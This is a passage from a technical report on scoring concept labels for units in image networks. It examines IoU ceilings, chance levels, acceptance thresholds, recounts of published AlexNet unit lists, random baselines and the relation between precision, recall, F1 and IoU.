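| 44% | 2.5% | 1.00 | 0.013 |
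| 80% | 4.5% | 0.56 | 0.016 |
| 100% | 5.6% | 0.44 | 0.017 |

Without the category rule, the ceiling would be 0.44 and the chance level 0.0015 in every row. With the rule, a unit active mainly on texture photographs has a chance level about ten times higher, but still less than half the acceptance threshold.

The rule also makes the ceiling depend on where a unit's extra activity falls. A "striped" unit that completely covers all the striped photographs can score 1 if the rest of its activity falls on striped shirts in street scenes, but only 0.44 if it falls on other texture photographs. The rule is meant to ignore activity on the shirts, because nobody labelled them as striped, but it would also ignore activity on dogs.

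Object labels come from the ADE20K and Pascal collections, which contain 32,313 images by Xiao and colleagues' count, about half of Broden. A unit active only on these images is on for nearly 1% of their pixels, so the largest object it can match covers about 24% of those pixels instead of 12.5%.

*Net2Vec* (2018), which matches concepts to single units and to combinations of units, keeps the 0.5% cutoff but narrows the set of images further, computing IoU only on those that contain the concept. Suppose an object appears in 491 images, the average for Broden, and covers a tenth of each. A unit whose activity is spread evenly would score about 0.005 by chance on those images, compared with 0.001 on all images with object labels. Activity on images without the object also doesn't lower the score in *Net2Vec*, so scores from the two methods aren't comparable.

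### Colours at loose cutoffs

In the previous section's sweeps, looser cutoffs produced more colour labels. Eleven colour names divide up all the pixels, so the average colour covers 1/11 of them, or 9.1%. At the standard cutoff, the highest IoU a unit can reach with a colour of that size is 0.055. If horses cover 0.5% of the dataset, a unit whose active pixels are all on brown could therefore lose the label "brown" to "horse" when a little over a tenth of those pixels are on horses. A colour that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels can't pass the acceptance threshold at that cutoff.

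Looser cutoffs make it much easier for a unit to match a colour. To reach an IoU of 0.04 for an average colour, a unit needs the colour on 74% of its active pixels at a cutoff of 0.5%, 39% at 1% and 13% at 4%. At 10% it needs only 7%, less than the 9.1% expected by chance. This largely explains why few units are matched to colours at tight cutoffs, even if many respond to them.

The same arithmetic may also explain why colours *win* at loose cutoffs, depending on how loose the cutoffs are. For example, a unit could have an IoU of 0.10 for horses at the standard cutoff, with all of its strongest activations on images that have object labels and its weaker activations completely random.

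| Cutoff | Horse | Average colour, by chance | Average colour, if 60% of the top 0.5% has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| 4% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

If the unit's activations overlap with brown only by chance, the IoU for "brown" exceeds the IoU for "horse" at a cutoff of a little over 5%. The loosest cutoff Zhou and colleagues tried was 4%, so chance overlap alone would not change this unit's label in their range. But horses are often brown. If 60% of the pixels with the strongest activations are brown, "brown" becomes the best label by the 4% cutoff and scores above the acceptance threshold, even though the weaker activations are unrelated to brown.

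The horse unit in their sweep may have changed its label in this way, but a real preference for brown would produce the same change. One could distinguish the two explanations by measuring how often the newly included pixels are brown. If the figure is close to brown's overall frequency, the weaker activations are no evidence of sensitivity to brown.

Textures gain from a looser cutoff too, because the category rule measures them only within the texture photographs. An average texture is more than ten times as common there as in the whole dataset. For a unit whose activity is spread evenly over the dataset, loosening the cutoff from 0.5% to 4% therefore raises the ceiling from 0.20 to 0.62. If textures were measured against the whole dataset, the same change would lower the ceiling from 0.44 to about 0.06.

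When a unit is on everywhere, its IoU with a concept is *p*, the fraction of pixels the concept covers, so the largest concept has the highest IoU for every such unit. La Rosa and colleagues assumed instead that the IoU of small concepts approaches 1 faster as the mask grows.

The same reasoning explains the labels found in untrained networks. For an unrelated mask of any fixed size, the expected IoU rises with *p*, so a search over formulas will favour the one that covers the most pixels. A union of three common colours is an obvious candidate. In the lowest range of activations in the trained ResNet18, the label covers on average 54% of the active pixels, and the active pixels cover 34% of the label. If label and range were unrelated, these two figures would be *p* and α, and both are plausible sizes for three common colours and a wide band of weak activations. The chance formula then gives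 0.26, close to the reported mean IoU of 0.27. This agreement doesn't prove independence, because the two percentages determine the IoU whether or not label and range are related, but chance overlap would be enough to explain the high score.

For any given concept, activation ranges of equal size have the same maximum IoU and the same chance level, so size can't explain why the top and bottom ranges matched different categories.

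### Correcting the score for size

One published correction subtracts the overlap expected by chance. La Rosa and colleagues describe this score, *ImRoU* (intersection minus random intersection over union), and credit it to Harth, who used it to reduce the number of scene labels in formulas. For images of *n* pixels each, it is

$$\mathrm{ImRoU}_r = \frac{\sum_x \left( |M(x) \cap L(x)| - \frac{r}{n}\,|M(x)|\,|L(x)| \right)}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup L(x)|}$$

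where *r* sets how much of the random overlap to subtract. In the two-image example with *r* = 1, the score for grass falls from 0.09 to exactly 0, and the score for dog falls from 0.25 to 0.125.

ImRoU computes the random overlap separately for each image, so a unit gets no credit for being active in the right images unless it is also active in the right places. This is too strict for scenes, because a scene label covers the whole image. The real and random overlaps are then always equal, so with *r* = 1 every scene scores 0 whatever the unit does. A smaller *r* lets scenes score above 0, but an unrelated concept then does too.

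Statisticians have a more general correction. *Normalised clustering accuracy* (2022), a paper on comparing ways of grouping data, gives the recipe for any index:

$$\text{adjusted} = \frac{\text{index} - \text{expected}}{\text{maximum} - \text{expected}}$$

*Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) compares sets of words, rather than pixels, using a chance-corrected Jaccard coefficient (another name for IoU). It approximates the coefficient's expected value from the sizes of the two sets. A negative score means the sets overlap less than they would by chance.

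Applying the recipe to units requires choosing a maximum. Using the ceiling removes a useful penalty for labels that are too broad. Suppose a unit is on for 0.5% of pixels, all of them on dogs, and that dogs cover 1% of the dataset and animals 4%. The plain IoU is 0.50 for "dog" and 0.125 for "animal". With the ceiling as the maximum, both labels get a corrected score of 1, so the score can no longer distinguish the right label from the broader one. With a maximum of 1, the corrected scores are 0.50 and 0.12.

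Subtracting chance matters most at loose cutoffs and makes little difference at the standard one, where the chance level is tiny. The ceiling is more useful when reported alongside the IoU, because an IoU of 0.05 is close to the maximum if the ceiling is 0.055 but far below it if the ceiling is 1.

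## Setting the acceptance threshold and counting units

Every unit has a best-matching concept, since some concept always has the highest IoU. The acceptance threshold determines which of these matches count. Let *s* be a unit's highest IoU and *c* the concept that gives it. At a threshold *t*, a layer has

$$N(t) = \#\{k : s_k > t\}, \qquad U(t) = \#\{c_k : s_k > t\}$$

where *N* is the number of units that pass and *U* is the number of unique detectors. *N* is the upper tail of the distribution of scores. It can only fall as *t* rises, and it falls fastest where many units have similar scores.

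### The values in use

Bau and colleagues used an acceptance threshold of 0.04 in 2017, and Zhou and colleagues kept it in the journal version. The work on GANs used 0.05, which is also the default in a later version of the dissection code. For the 2020 work on classifiers, *dissect_all.sh* sets the threshold back to 0.04. Bau presents the script's repository as the code for the 2020 paper in *What is the Role of a Neuron?*.

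An IoU threshold of 0.04 was a stricter test in 2017 than in 2020, because the script also doubles the activation cutoff from 0.5% to 1%. The IoU expected by chance can't exceed the cutoff, so 0.04 was at least eight times the chance level in 2017 but may be only four times that level in 2020.

Bau and colleagues don't explain why they chose 0.04. They argue, and Zhou and colleagues repeat, that the counts change with the threshold but "relative orderings remain stable". Both groups thus accept that the counts are arbitrary and claim only that a network with more detectors than another at 0.04 will also have more at other thresholds. Neither paper gives counts at other thresholds alongside this claim, but the unit lists on the project's website allow a partial test.

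### Recounting a published layer

MIT CSAIL lists the best label and IoU of all 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places, after 1,200,818 training steps. A second MIT CSAIL list covers the same layer after 2,400,818 steps. Counting from the two lists gives:

| Threshold | Units, earlier | Concepts, earlier | Units, later | Concepts, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 102 | 64 | 99 | 61 |
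| 0.06 | 65 | 45 | 60 | 44 |
| 0.08 | 30 | 25 | 27 | 25 |
| 0.10 | 16 | 14 | 17 | 15 |

The first row is exact, but the other rows may include units up to 0.005 below the stated threshold because the lists round scores to two decimals.

Above 0.06, the number of units that pass roughly halves with each 0.02 increase in the threshold. Even the small difference between the two thresholds in use matters. Of the 102 units in the earlier list, between 65 and 90 would pass at 0.05, so raising the threshold to 0.05 would remove about 12% to 36% of the detectors.

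The scores have no gap between a low group and a high group where the threshold would naturally go. In the earlier list, 116 units have a score that rounds to 0.02 or 0.03, 28 have one that rounds to 0.04, and 25 have one that rounds to 0.05. The threshold is just beyond the bulk of the distribution, which may be why it seemed reasonable, but many units still score close to it. Of the 28 units at 0.04, 12 pass and 16 fail. Units 87 and 88 both have the label "grass" and a rounded score of 0.04, but only unit 87 counts as a detector.

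The labels are fairly stable over training. In both lists, 96 units pass at 0.04, and 90 of these keep the same label. Some of the six changes are between similar concepts, such as "sofa" and "seat cushion", but one unit changes from "road" to "ceiling".

The number of unique detectors falls a little more slowly than the number of accepted units as the threshold rises, because a unit that drops out often shares its label with one that stays. In the earlier list, six units detect grass at 0.04 and two still do at 0.10, but grass counts as one concept at both thresholds.

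### Many units, few concepts

The number of detectors and the number of distinct concepts they match can differ much more. MIT CSAIL also lists the 384 units in an AlexNet's fourth convolutional layer after only 1,108 training steps. At a threshold of 0.04, 166 of them (43%) pass, a slightly larger share than in the fully trained last layer, but they match only 20 concepts. "Grass" is assigned to 42 units, "banded" to 37 and "sky" to 20, so these three concepts account for 60% of the detectors.

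Forty units still pass at a threshold of 0.10, compared with 16 in the trained last layer, and the forty share just four labels. Broden classes grass and sky as objects, but both have distinctive colours and textures, so a simple filter can match them without recognising objects in any richer sense. A layer can therefore have many matched units when it has learned very little so far.

The same thing happens within the last layer alone. In an early MIT CSAIL list for that layer, 88 of 256 units pass and match 29 concepts, compared with 102 units and 64 concepts at 1,200,818 steps. The number of units rose by 16% while the number of concepts more than doubled. Unit 2, one of ten grass detectors in the early list, later became a tree detector, and unit 230 went from "sky" to "skyscraper". Most of the progress here consists of units moving to different concepts, which a count of units does not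 measure.

A concept with many units does not necessarily have units that match it better. For the object detectors in ResNet-152, Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between the number of units for each object and the average IoU of those units.

The number of unique detectors is therefore the better measure of a layer's variety, but it depends on how finely the vocabulary divides concepts. Broden has separate labels for "banded", "lined" and "striped", so three units that respond to much the same pattern may count as three unique detectors. The total of 64 in the trained layer also includes "skyscraper" twice, once as an object and once as a scene.

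### Does the order of networks stay the same?

The lists support the claim about orderings when the gap between networks is large. The table compares the trained last layer with the last layer of a network trained to predict sound, also from MIT CSAIL, and with the barely trained fourth layer. Each cell gives units first, then concepts.

| Threshold | Places, last layer | Sound, last layer | Fourth layer, 1,108 steps |
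|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 102 / 64 | 48 / 21 | 166 / 20 |
| 0.06 | 65 / 45 | 26 / 12 | 115 / 12 |
| 0.08 | 30 / 25 | 8 / 5 | 60 / 6 |
| 0.10 | 16 / 14 | 2 / 2 | 40 / 4 |

The Places network is ahead of the sound network on both counts at every threshold, but the size of its lead varies. It has about twice as many matched units at a threshold of 0.04 and eight times as many at 0.10, so a claim such as "twice as interpretable" would depend on the threshold.

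When two counts are close, their order can change with the threshold. The sound network has one more unique detector than the barely trained layer at 0.04, the same number at 0.06, and fewer at 0.08 and 0.10. The earlier snapshot of the Places network is ahead of the later one at 0.04 but behind it at 0.10. These differences are only one to three detectors, and the first comparison involves layers of different depth and width, so they don't overturn the published ranking of architectures. But the ordering claim isn't true in general, and it needs checking wherever two networks are within a few detectors of each other.

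Counting concepts instead of matched units can change how networks rank, even with the threshold fixed. At 0.04, another network on the MIT CSAIL site has more matched units than the sound network (60 versus 48) but fewer concepts (16 versus 21).

Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) tested a range of thresholds with a different score in *Concept-Monitor*, which tracks how the labels of units change while a network trains. Their main score comes from CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and text to measure how well each concept fits each image, so it needs no concept masks. A unit counts as interpretable if its best score is above a threshold τ.

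Khan and colleagues varied τ for a ResNet-18 trained on Places. At most values, later layers had more interpretable units than earlier ones, and more of their labels were objects and scenes. At very high values, some layers had no interpretable units left, so the layers couldn't be compared. Khan and colleagues add that τ has to suit the score, so their values can't be carried over to IoU. The result is encouraging, but it comes from comparing very different layers of one network, and the lists above suggest that such comparisons are easy.

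The same work has a striking example of a count moving against variety. Khan and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards a network for covering many concepts. To measure coverage, they placed units and concepts in a shared space and averaged the distance from each concept to its nearest unit:

$$d = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i=1}^{|A|} \min_j \lVert u_j - f(a_i)\rVert$$

Here *A* is the set of concepts, *f*(*a*) is the position of concept *a*, and *u* is the position of a unit, a weighted average of the positions of the concepts the unit resembles. A lower *d* means better coverage. The new term lowered *d* from 0.39 to 0.36 in ResNet-18 and from 0.31 to 0.27 in ResNet-50, and accuracy rose slightly in both. But the number of interpretable units increased from 106 to 148 in ResNet-18 and fell from 544 to 361 in ResNet-50.

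Because *d* has no acceptance threshold, it avoids the problem of units that score just above or below one. It does have a "temperature" parameter, which controls how strongly a unit's best concepts dominate its position. At high temperatures, every concept had nearly the same weight, so *d* barely changed during training.

### What a count should be compared with

A count of 64 unique detectors is hard to interpret without knowing how many a less meaningful set of units would have. Three comparisons are useful, each for answering a different question.

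#### Rotating the layer

Bau and colleagues replaced a layer's 256 units with mixtures of them by applying a rotation chosen uniformly at random, and the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. They also tried several partial rotations, and the number decreased as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on Places and one on ImageNet. The number fell in both, but more in the Places network, which they attributed to that network having more interpretable units to lose.

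A rotated layer is not a baseline for pure chance, because the mixtures still contain everything the layer has learned. In a layer with 64 unique detectors, an 80% drop would leave about 13, and some of these would be real but weaker responses to their concepts. Zhou and colleagues mention mixtures that seem to detect heads. The top images for these mixtures look highly consistent, but the mixtures have a lower IoU over the whole dataset than the best single unit.

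The website also has an MIT CSAIL list from a run named *rotation_100*, apparently a full rotation, for a fourth convolutional layer with 384 units. At a threshold of 0.04, 49 units pass and match 17 concepts. Of these units, 22 are labeled "grid", and the best has an IoU of 0.17. Only one unit in the trained last layer scores higher, a car detector at 0.19. So a high score for a single unit, at least for a texture, doesn't prove that the unit is special.

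Raising the threshold seems to separate the rotated layer from the trained one more clearly. Between 0.04 and 0.06, the rotated layer drops from 17 concepts to 7, while the trained last layer drops from 64 to 45. This is only suggestive, because the layers are at different depths. Plotting the counts for a single layer, with and without rotation, against the threshold would show where the difference is greatest. That would be a much better reason for choosing a threshold than any given for 0.04.

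#### Shuffling the labels

To find out how many matches would arise by chance, one can give each image the concept masks of another image from the same source collection. One then recomputes the IoU of every unit with every concept and records each unit's highest score.

Shuffling whole masks preserves their sizes, shapes and usual positions. Sky masks are mostly near the top of an image, so a unit that responds to the top of every image would score about as well for "sky" after the shuffle as before. The similar scores would show that the unit's label has nothing to do with the content of the images.

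A shuffle needs to follow the category rule, so each image should get a mask from its own collection. Giving a street scene the label of a texture photograph would change which images enter the sums as well as their labels.

#### Taking the best of 1,197

Recording the highest score after each shuffle also deals with a less obvious problem. A unit gets its label from the best of 1,197 concepts, so it has 1,197 chances to pass the threshold by accident. If each unrelated concept had a probability *q* of passing, and the concepts were independent, the probability that at least one would pass is

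$$1 - (1-q)^{1197}$$

With *q* at one in a thousand, this probability is 70%. To keep it below 5% for each unit, *q* must be at most 0.05/1,197, or about one in 24,000. This limit, called the Bonferroni correction, holds whether or not the concepts are independent. Even then, a layer of 256 units with no relation to any concept could have up to 13 false detectors on average.

Estimating such a small *q* separately for each concept would take a huge number of shuffles. It is easier to record a unit's highest score over all concepts in each shuffle. After 1,000 shuffles, the unit has 1,000 of these scores, and its threshold is the level that only 5% of them exceed. This threshold already accounts for matching the unit to the best-scoring of many concepts.

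*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* compares units' best scores with scores from random pairings, but does not adjust for the best score being the maximum over many concepts. A random pairing is a single draw, so some of the gap would appear even if the units responded to nothing in particular.

A match that passes a corrected threshold is unlikely to be due to chance. However, with tens of thousands of images, even a weak association can pass, so the corrected threshold is only a minimum for accepting a unit as a detector.

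### Comparison with human judgement

People find more units interpretable than pass the 0.04 threshold. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, 194 units (76%) have an accepted human description, whereas only about 40% of units in the published lists for such a layer pass the threshold.

To obtain human descriptions, Zhou and colleagues had three people independently write a short phrase for each unit after seeing its top image patches, and state how confident they were. The most common phrase became the unit's description, or the most confident one if all three differed. Other raters then judged whether the description was valid. For the units that passed, raters voted on the human descriptions and the automatic labels in random order, without knowing which was which.

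Positive votes for the automatic labels in the last layer averaged 71%, but the results vary a lot by type of concept:

| Type | Units | Positive votes, human description | Positive votes, automatic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 114 | 90% | 75% |
| Texture | 23 | 96% | 39% |
| Scene | 21 | 81% | 86% |
| Part | 16 | 88% | 75% |
| Colour | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| Material | 8 | 100% | 75% |

Some of these groups are very small, so the differences between parts, colours and materials mean little, but the gap for textures is too large to dismiss. In two examples of the problem from lower layers, the method chose "chequered" where people saw "windows", and "crosswalk" where they saw "horizontal lines". Both automatic labels describe something visible in the patches, but people would not have chosen them.

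Textures make up 35 of the 102 detectors at a threshold of 0.04 in the earlier list, and 23 of the 65 at 0.06, which is almost the same share. Raising a single threshold for all categories therefore removes good object labels about as fast as doubtful texture labels. A separate threshold for each category would make more sense, particularly since the category rule gives textures a higher chance level.

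For objects, the human check suggests that 0.04 may be too strict. Raters voted on the automatic labels for all 194 units and approved 71% of them, or about 138, well above the 102 or 99 units that pass. If the AlexNet in the check is similar to the one in the lists, raters must have approved many labels with an IoU below 0.04. They saw only each unit's top patches, so their approval doesn't show that a label describes the whole unit well. But someone who wants candidate labels to inspect by hand would lose many useful ones at 0.04.

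### Is 0.04 far too low?

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, takes the opposite view. Freiesleben, a philosopher who doubts that single units represent human concepts, accepts from the rotation result that the match between units and concepts isn't random, but finds the scores unimpressive. Even the best examples reach an IoU of only about 30%, which Freiesleben reads as a 30% match between the unit's active regions and the concept. Freiesleben also calls the threshold of 0.04 "surprisingly low". Only a small fraction of ResNet's units pass it, only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit, and as many as 37 units share the label "airplane".

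Defenders have a good reply to the first point. The union of two masks is at least as large as either mask alone, so

$$\frac{|M \cap L|}{|M|} \ge \mathrm{IoU}, \qquad \frac{|M \cap L|}{|L|} \ge \mathrm{IoU}$$

The best "train" unit Bau and colleagues display has an IoU of 0.29, so at least 29% of its active pixels are on trains. If trains covered the same area as the unit's mask, the figure would be 45%. If trains covered 1.7% of the dataset, no unit could score higher than 0.29 at a cutoff of 0.5%, so the figure would be nearly 100%. The IoU alone doesn't determine where the unit falls in this range.

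The claim that only a small fraction of units match concepts also looks wrong. Zhou, Bau and Torralba counted 858 object detectors in a ResNet trained on ImageNet, which is 42% of the layer if it has the usual 2,048 units. The number of concepts without a unit is weak evidence in any case. Many of Broden's concepts don't help with the network's task, and the lack of units for them is not evidence about the labels of the units that do match.

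Freiesleben makes a stronger case about the threshold itself. By the same inequality, an IoU of 0.04 guarantees only that 4% of a unit's active pixels are on the concept. If the concept is as large as the unit's mask, the figure is 7.7%. This is about 15 times the rate expected by chance, so the association is real. But more than nine tenths of the unit's strongest activations are on something else, which makes it misleading to call the unit a "detector".

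Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found a similar problem with whole images. They took units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had identified as object detectors and tested how well each one distinguished images with its object from images without it. The units often missed the object or responded when it was absent.

Freiesleben also objects that a unit represents a concept only if the network uses the unit when it deals with that concept. Freiesleben cites experiments in which removing units reduced performance on the affected class by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case, and considers this too little. No threshold can meet this objection, because IoU measures only where a unit is active, and a unit could score 1 and still have no influence on the output.

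A stricter threshold does not easily solve the other problem either. It would have to be 0.5 to guarantee that at least half of a unit's active pixels are on the concept, and none of the units that Bau and colleagues display comes close to that. It would also exclude units whose active pixels are all on the concept if that concept covers more than 1% of the dataset. Reporting the two shares in the inequality separately is more informative for judging a single label.

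## Precision, recall, F1 and IoU on the same masks

The share of a unit's active pixels that lie on a concept and the share of the concept's pixels where the unit is on both come from one small table of counts, and so does IoU. Every input, whether a pixel or a whole image, belongs in one of four cells:

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Unit on | a | b |
| Unit off | c | d |

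In the two-image example from the first section, the unit is on at four of the 32 pixels and three of those are on a dog, so *a* = 3, *b* = 1, *c* = 8 and *d* = 20. For grass, the counts are 1, 3, 7 and 21. The usual scores are simple functions of these counts.

| Score | Formula | Dog | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | a / (a + b) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Precision | a / (a + c) | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| IoU | a / (a + b + c) | 0.25 | 0.09 |
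| F1 | 2a / (2a + b + c) | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy | (a + d) / (a + b + c + d) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Balanced accuracy | average of a / (a + b) and d / (c + d) | 0.73 | 0.50 |

*Recall* is the share of the unit's "on" inputs that contain the concept. *Precision* is the share of the concept's inputs on which the unit is on. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low unless both are reasonably high. *Accuracy* is the share of all inputs on which the unit and the concept label agree. *Balanced accuracy* computes that share separately for inputs where the unit is on and inputs where it is off, then averages the two.

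Accuracy is a poor score here because *d* is usually far larger than the other counts. It gives dog and grass almost the same score, although the unit has no relation to grass. A label that covered no pixels would score 0.88, well above dog. At the standard cutoff of 0.5%, an empty label has an accuracy of 99.5% for every unit. Balanced accuracy avoids this flaw because an unrelated label scores 0.5 on average, whatever its size.

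### Two names for one quantity

Precision and recall compare a classifier's predictions with the truth, and either the label or the unit can be treated as the prediction. If the label "dog" is treated as a prediction that the unit is on wherever there is a dog, the truth is where the unit is actually on. Then *a*/(*a* + *b*) is recall, the share of true cases that the prediction finds. If the unit is instead treated as a dog classifier, the annotations are the truth, and the same fraction is precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct.

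Switching roles therefore swaps the names "precision" and "recall", along with "false positive" and "false negative". IoU, F1 and accuracy treat *b* and *c* alike, so they don't change. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* treats the label as the prediction and calls this choice arbitrary. From here on, recall and precision have the meanings in the table above, even for results published under the opposite names.

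Precision and recall are often named the other way round. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) asked people what the 60 images that most activated a unit had in common. If 50 of the 60 showed a lamp, the unit had a "precision" of 0.83, and units above 0.75 counted as object detectors. In this report's terms, that is recall, measured only on the top images.

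Balanced accuracy also has two versions. The version Bau and colleagues used for their "airplane" unit averages over images with and without the concept. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* calls this version *inverse balanced accuracy*. For the dog example, it is 0.61 instead of 0.73.

### The pet unit

A small example in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* shows how recall and precision err in opposite directions. The probe dataset has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit activates on the dogs and the cat, so the correct label is "pet". The paper gives recall, precision and IoU for four candidate labels, and the other two columns can be calculated from the same counts.

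| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

Recall is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", because every image that activates the unit shows a pet, which is also an animal. Precision is perfect for "pet", "dog" and "cat", because the unit activates on every dog and every cat. Only "pet" gets a perfect IoU and F1.

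Balanced accuracy is also highest for "pet" here, but only because the unit is on for half the images. Suppose the dataset had another 994 images with no animals, and the unit was off for all of them. Only *d* would change, so recall, precision, IoU and F1 would stay the same. The balanced accuracy of "animal" would rise from 0.5 to 0.998, almost the same as "pet", while "dog" would stay at 0.83. For units that are rarely on, balanced accuracy therefore penalizes broad labels hardly more than recall does. The same weakness appears in tests that add false labels to a correct concept.

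The sizes of the masks explain the opposite errors. Recall and precision have the same numerator, so their ratio depends only on the activation cutoff α and the concept frequency *p*:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}} = \frac{a+b}{a+c} = \frac{\alpha}{p}$$

For a single concept at a fixed cutoff, precision and recall rise and fall together. They disagree only between concepts of different sizes, and choosing a label involves comparing such concepts. An unrelated concept has an expected recall of *p*, so recall favours common concepts, and a label that covered every pixel would score 1. Precision has the same chance level, α, for every concept, but it can't exceed α/*p*. This favours rare concepts, which can reach 1 if their few pixels happen to lie inside the unit's mask.

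IoU combines the two scores in a simple way:

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{IoU}} = \frac{1}{\text{recall}} + \frac{1}{\text{precision}} - 1$$

If the label is too narrow but otherwise correct, as with "dog", precision is 1 and IoU equals recall. If it is too broad but covers everything the unit responds to, as with "animal", recall is 1 and IoU equals precision. An IoU of 0.5 could come from either error, so someone repairing a label also needs precision and recall.

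### F1 and IoU

F1 and IoU use the same three counts, and each determines the other. Dividing the top and bottom of F1 by *a* + *b* + *c* gives

$$\mathrm{F1} = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{IoU}}{1+\mathrm{IoU}}$$

because (2*a* + *b* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*) is 1 + IoU. The right-hand side always increases with IoU: its derivative is 2/(1 + IoU)², which is positive. So if one label has a higher IoU than another it also has a higher F1, and the two scores always choose the same label for a unit.

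However, the same threshold is stricter for IoU than for F1. An IoU of 0.04 corresponds to an F1 of 0.077, while an F1 of 0.04 corresponds to an IoU of just over 0.02, which would fall where the published AlexNet list has many closely spaced scores. F1 is nearly twice IoU for poor matches, and the two converge as the match becomes perfect.

Mean IoU and mean F1 over several units can also rank methods differently. If one method gives two units IoUs of 0.10 and 0.50 and another gives them 0.29 each, the first has the higher mean IoU (0.30 against 0.29) but the lower mean F1 (0.42 against 0.45). Averaging F1 favours more even results, so a paper that compares methods by their mean score should say which metric it averages.

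### High recall and low precision in AlexNet

The choice of score can reverse the conclusion about a real unit. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) studied 5,210 units in the last three hidden layers of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They recorded each unit's activation on 721,536 images that the network had classified correctly, and computed several measures of how selective the unit was for one class.

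Recall on the 60 most activating images gave some of the high estimates. In the last hidden layer, 14 of 2,239 units scored above 0.9. Another measure, *class-conditional mean activation selectivity* (CCMAS), gave many more. It compares the unit's mean activation on a class *A* with its mean on all other images:

$$\mathrm{CCMAS} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

In the same layer, 1,487 units scored above 0.9. A typical unit stays near zero on most images, so the second mean is tiny and a modest response to one class is enough for a high score. A unit that responded to a single image of a class and to nothing else would get the maximum score of 1. One real unit scored 0.81 for both "maypole" and "chainsaw", although the most frequent class among its top images was "orangutan".

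Measures that also count missed images gave much lower scores. Gale and colleagues use two thresholds to examine one unit that appears to detect Monarch butterflies. The last column, calculated from their figures, treats each image as one input.

| Unit counts as on for | Recall | Precision | IoU over images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its 60 most activating images | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Images above the "maximum informedness" threshold | about 0.01 | at least 0.82 | about 0.01 |

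At the strict threshold, the unit responds to 60 images, 59 of them Monarchs, but it misses the rest of the dataset's 1,241 Monarchs. At the loose threshold, it responds to most of the Monarchs, but about 99% of its responses are false alarms. Every unit in the study had a false-alarm share of at least 96% at its own loose threshold.

That last figure sounds worse than it is, because the high false-alarm shares come partly from choosing the threshold with a score that ignores how rare the class is. That score, *informedness*, is the share of the class above the threshold plus the share of other images below it, minus 1. It is inverse balanced accuracy on a different scale, and it gives the 1,241 Monarchs as much weight as the roughly 720,000 other images. Letting through a tenth of the other images lowers informedness by only 0.1 but produces nearly 60 false alarms for every Monarch. Choosing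 the threshold to maximise F1 would have been a fairer test.

Gale and colleagues also report a result that doesn't depend on that choice. For each unit, they counted how many images of a class activated it more than any image from another class did. For the best unit in the network, this was 8% of the images in its class. One odd image from another class is enough to end the count, but allowing 5% false alarms gave similar results.

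The units tested in GoogLeNet and VGG-16 counted as "bus" detectors by the usual IoU threshold. Of the 100,000 images in the test set, 300 showed buses. Buses never made up more than 58% of a unit's top 100 images. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" (0.11) had no buses in its top 100.

A share of 58% is still nearly 200 times what chance would give. ImageNet also gives each image only one class, so a bus in the background of another picture counts as absent. The IoUs come from a different dataset as well. These points may explain the units with middling results, but they don't easily explain a "bus detector" with no buses among its top images.

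Part of the dispute is over the word "detector". Gale and colleagues suggest, as one reasonable standard, that a detector should have some threshold that gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. Precision and recall would then both be above 0.5, which requires an IoU above one third. Even the "train" unit in ResNet-152 falls short of that standard on pixels. Pixels are a harder test than images, though, because a unit can identify every image that contains a train without outlining any of the trains.

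### Why longer formulas have higher IoU

Low recall could mean that a unit responds to several things and the label names only one of them. Compositional explanations address this by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) applied the method to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The mean IoU of the best label rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. For one unit, the best label changed from "bullring" (IoU 0.05) to a list of sports grounds that excluded football fields (IoU 0.17).

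The sports grounds are clearly a better description than "bullring". But allowing ten concepts can't lower the score, because the search can always keep the best formula with one. The requirement for adding a concept with OR is also low, and is the same as for loosening the activation cutoff, with the roles of unit and concept reversed. At an IoU of 0.059, an extra concept improves the score if the unit is on at at least 5.6% of the pixels it adds to the label.

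The gain in IoU can also hide a loss of precision. For example, if a unit is on at 1,000 pixels and a label covers 500, with 100 in common, recall is 0.10, precision is 0.20 and IoU is 0.07. Extending the label with a concept that covers 1,000 new pixels, 100 of them active, doubles recall to 0.20 and raises IoU to 0.09, but lowers precision to 0.13.

AND NOT instead removes pixels from the label. This can only lower recall or leave it unchanged, but it raises IoU if the unit is on at a small enough share of the removed pixels. With enough operations of both kinds, a formula can match a unit's mask more and more closely. La Rosa and Gilpin note that their upper estimate of the achievable IoU would go to 1 if formulas had no length limit. The real IoU stays below 1 because no formula can separate two pixels with identical labels. Mu and Andreas found little improvement from formulas longer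 than ten concepts.

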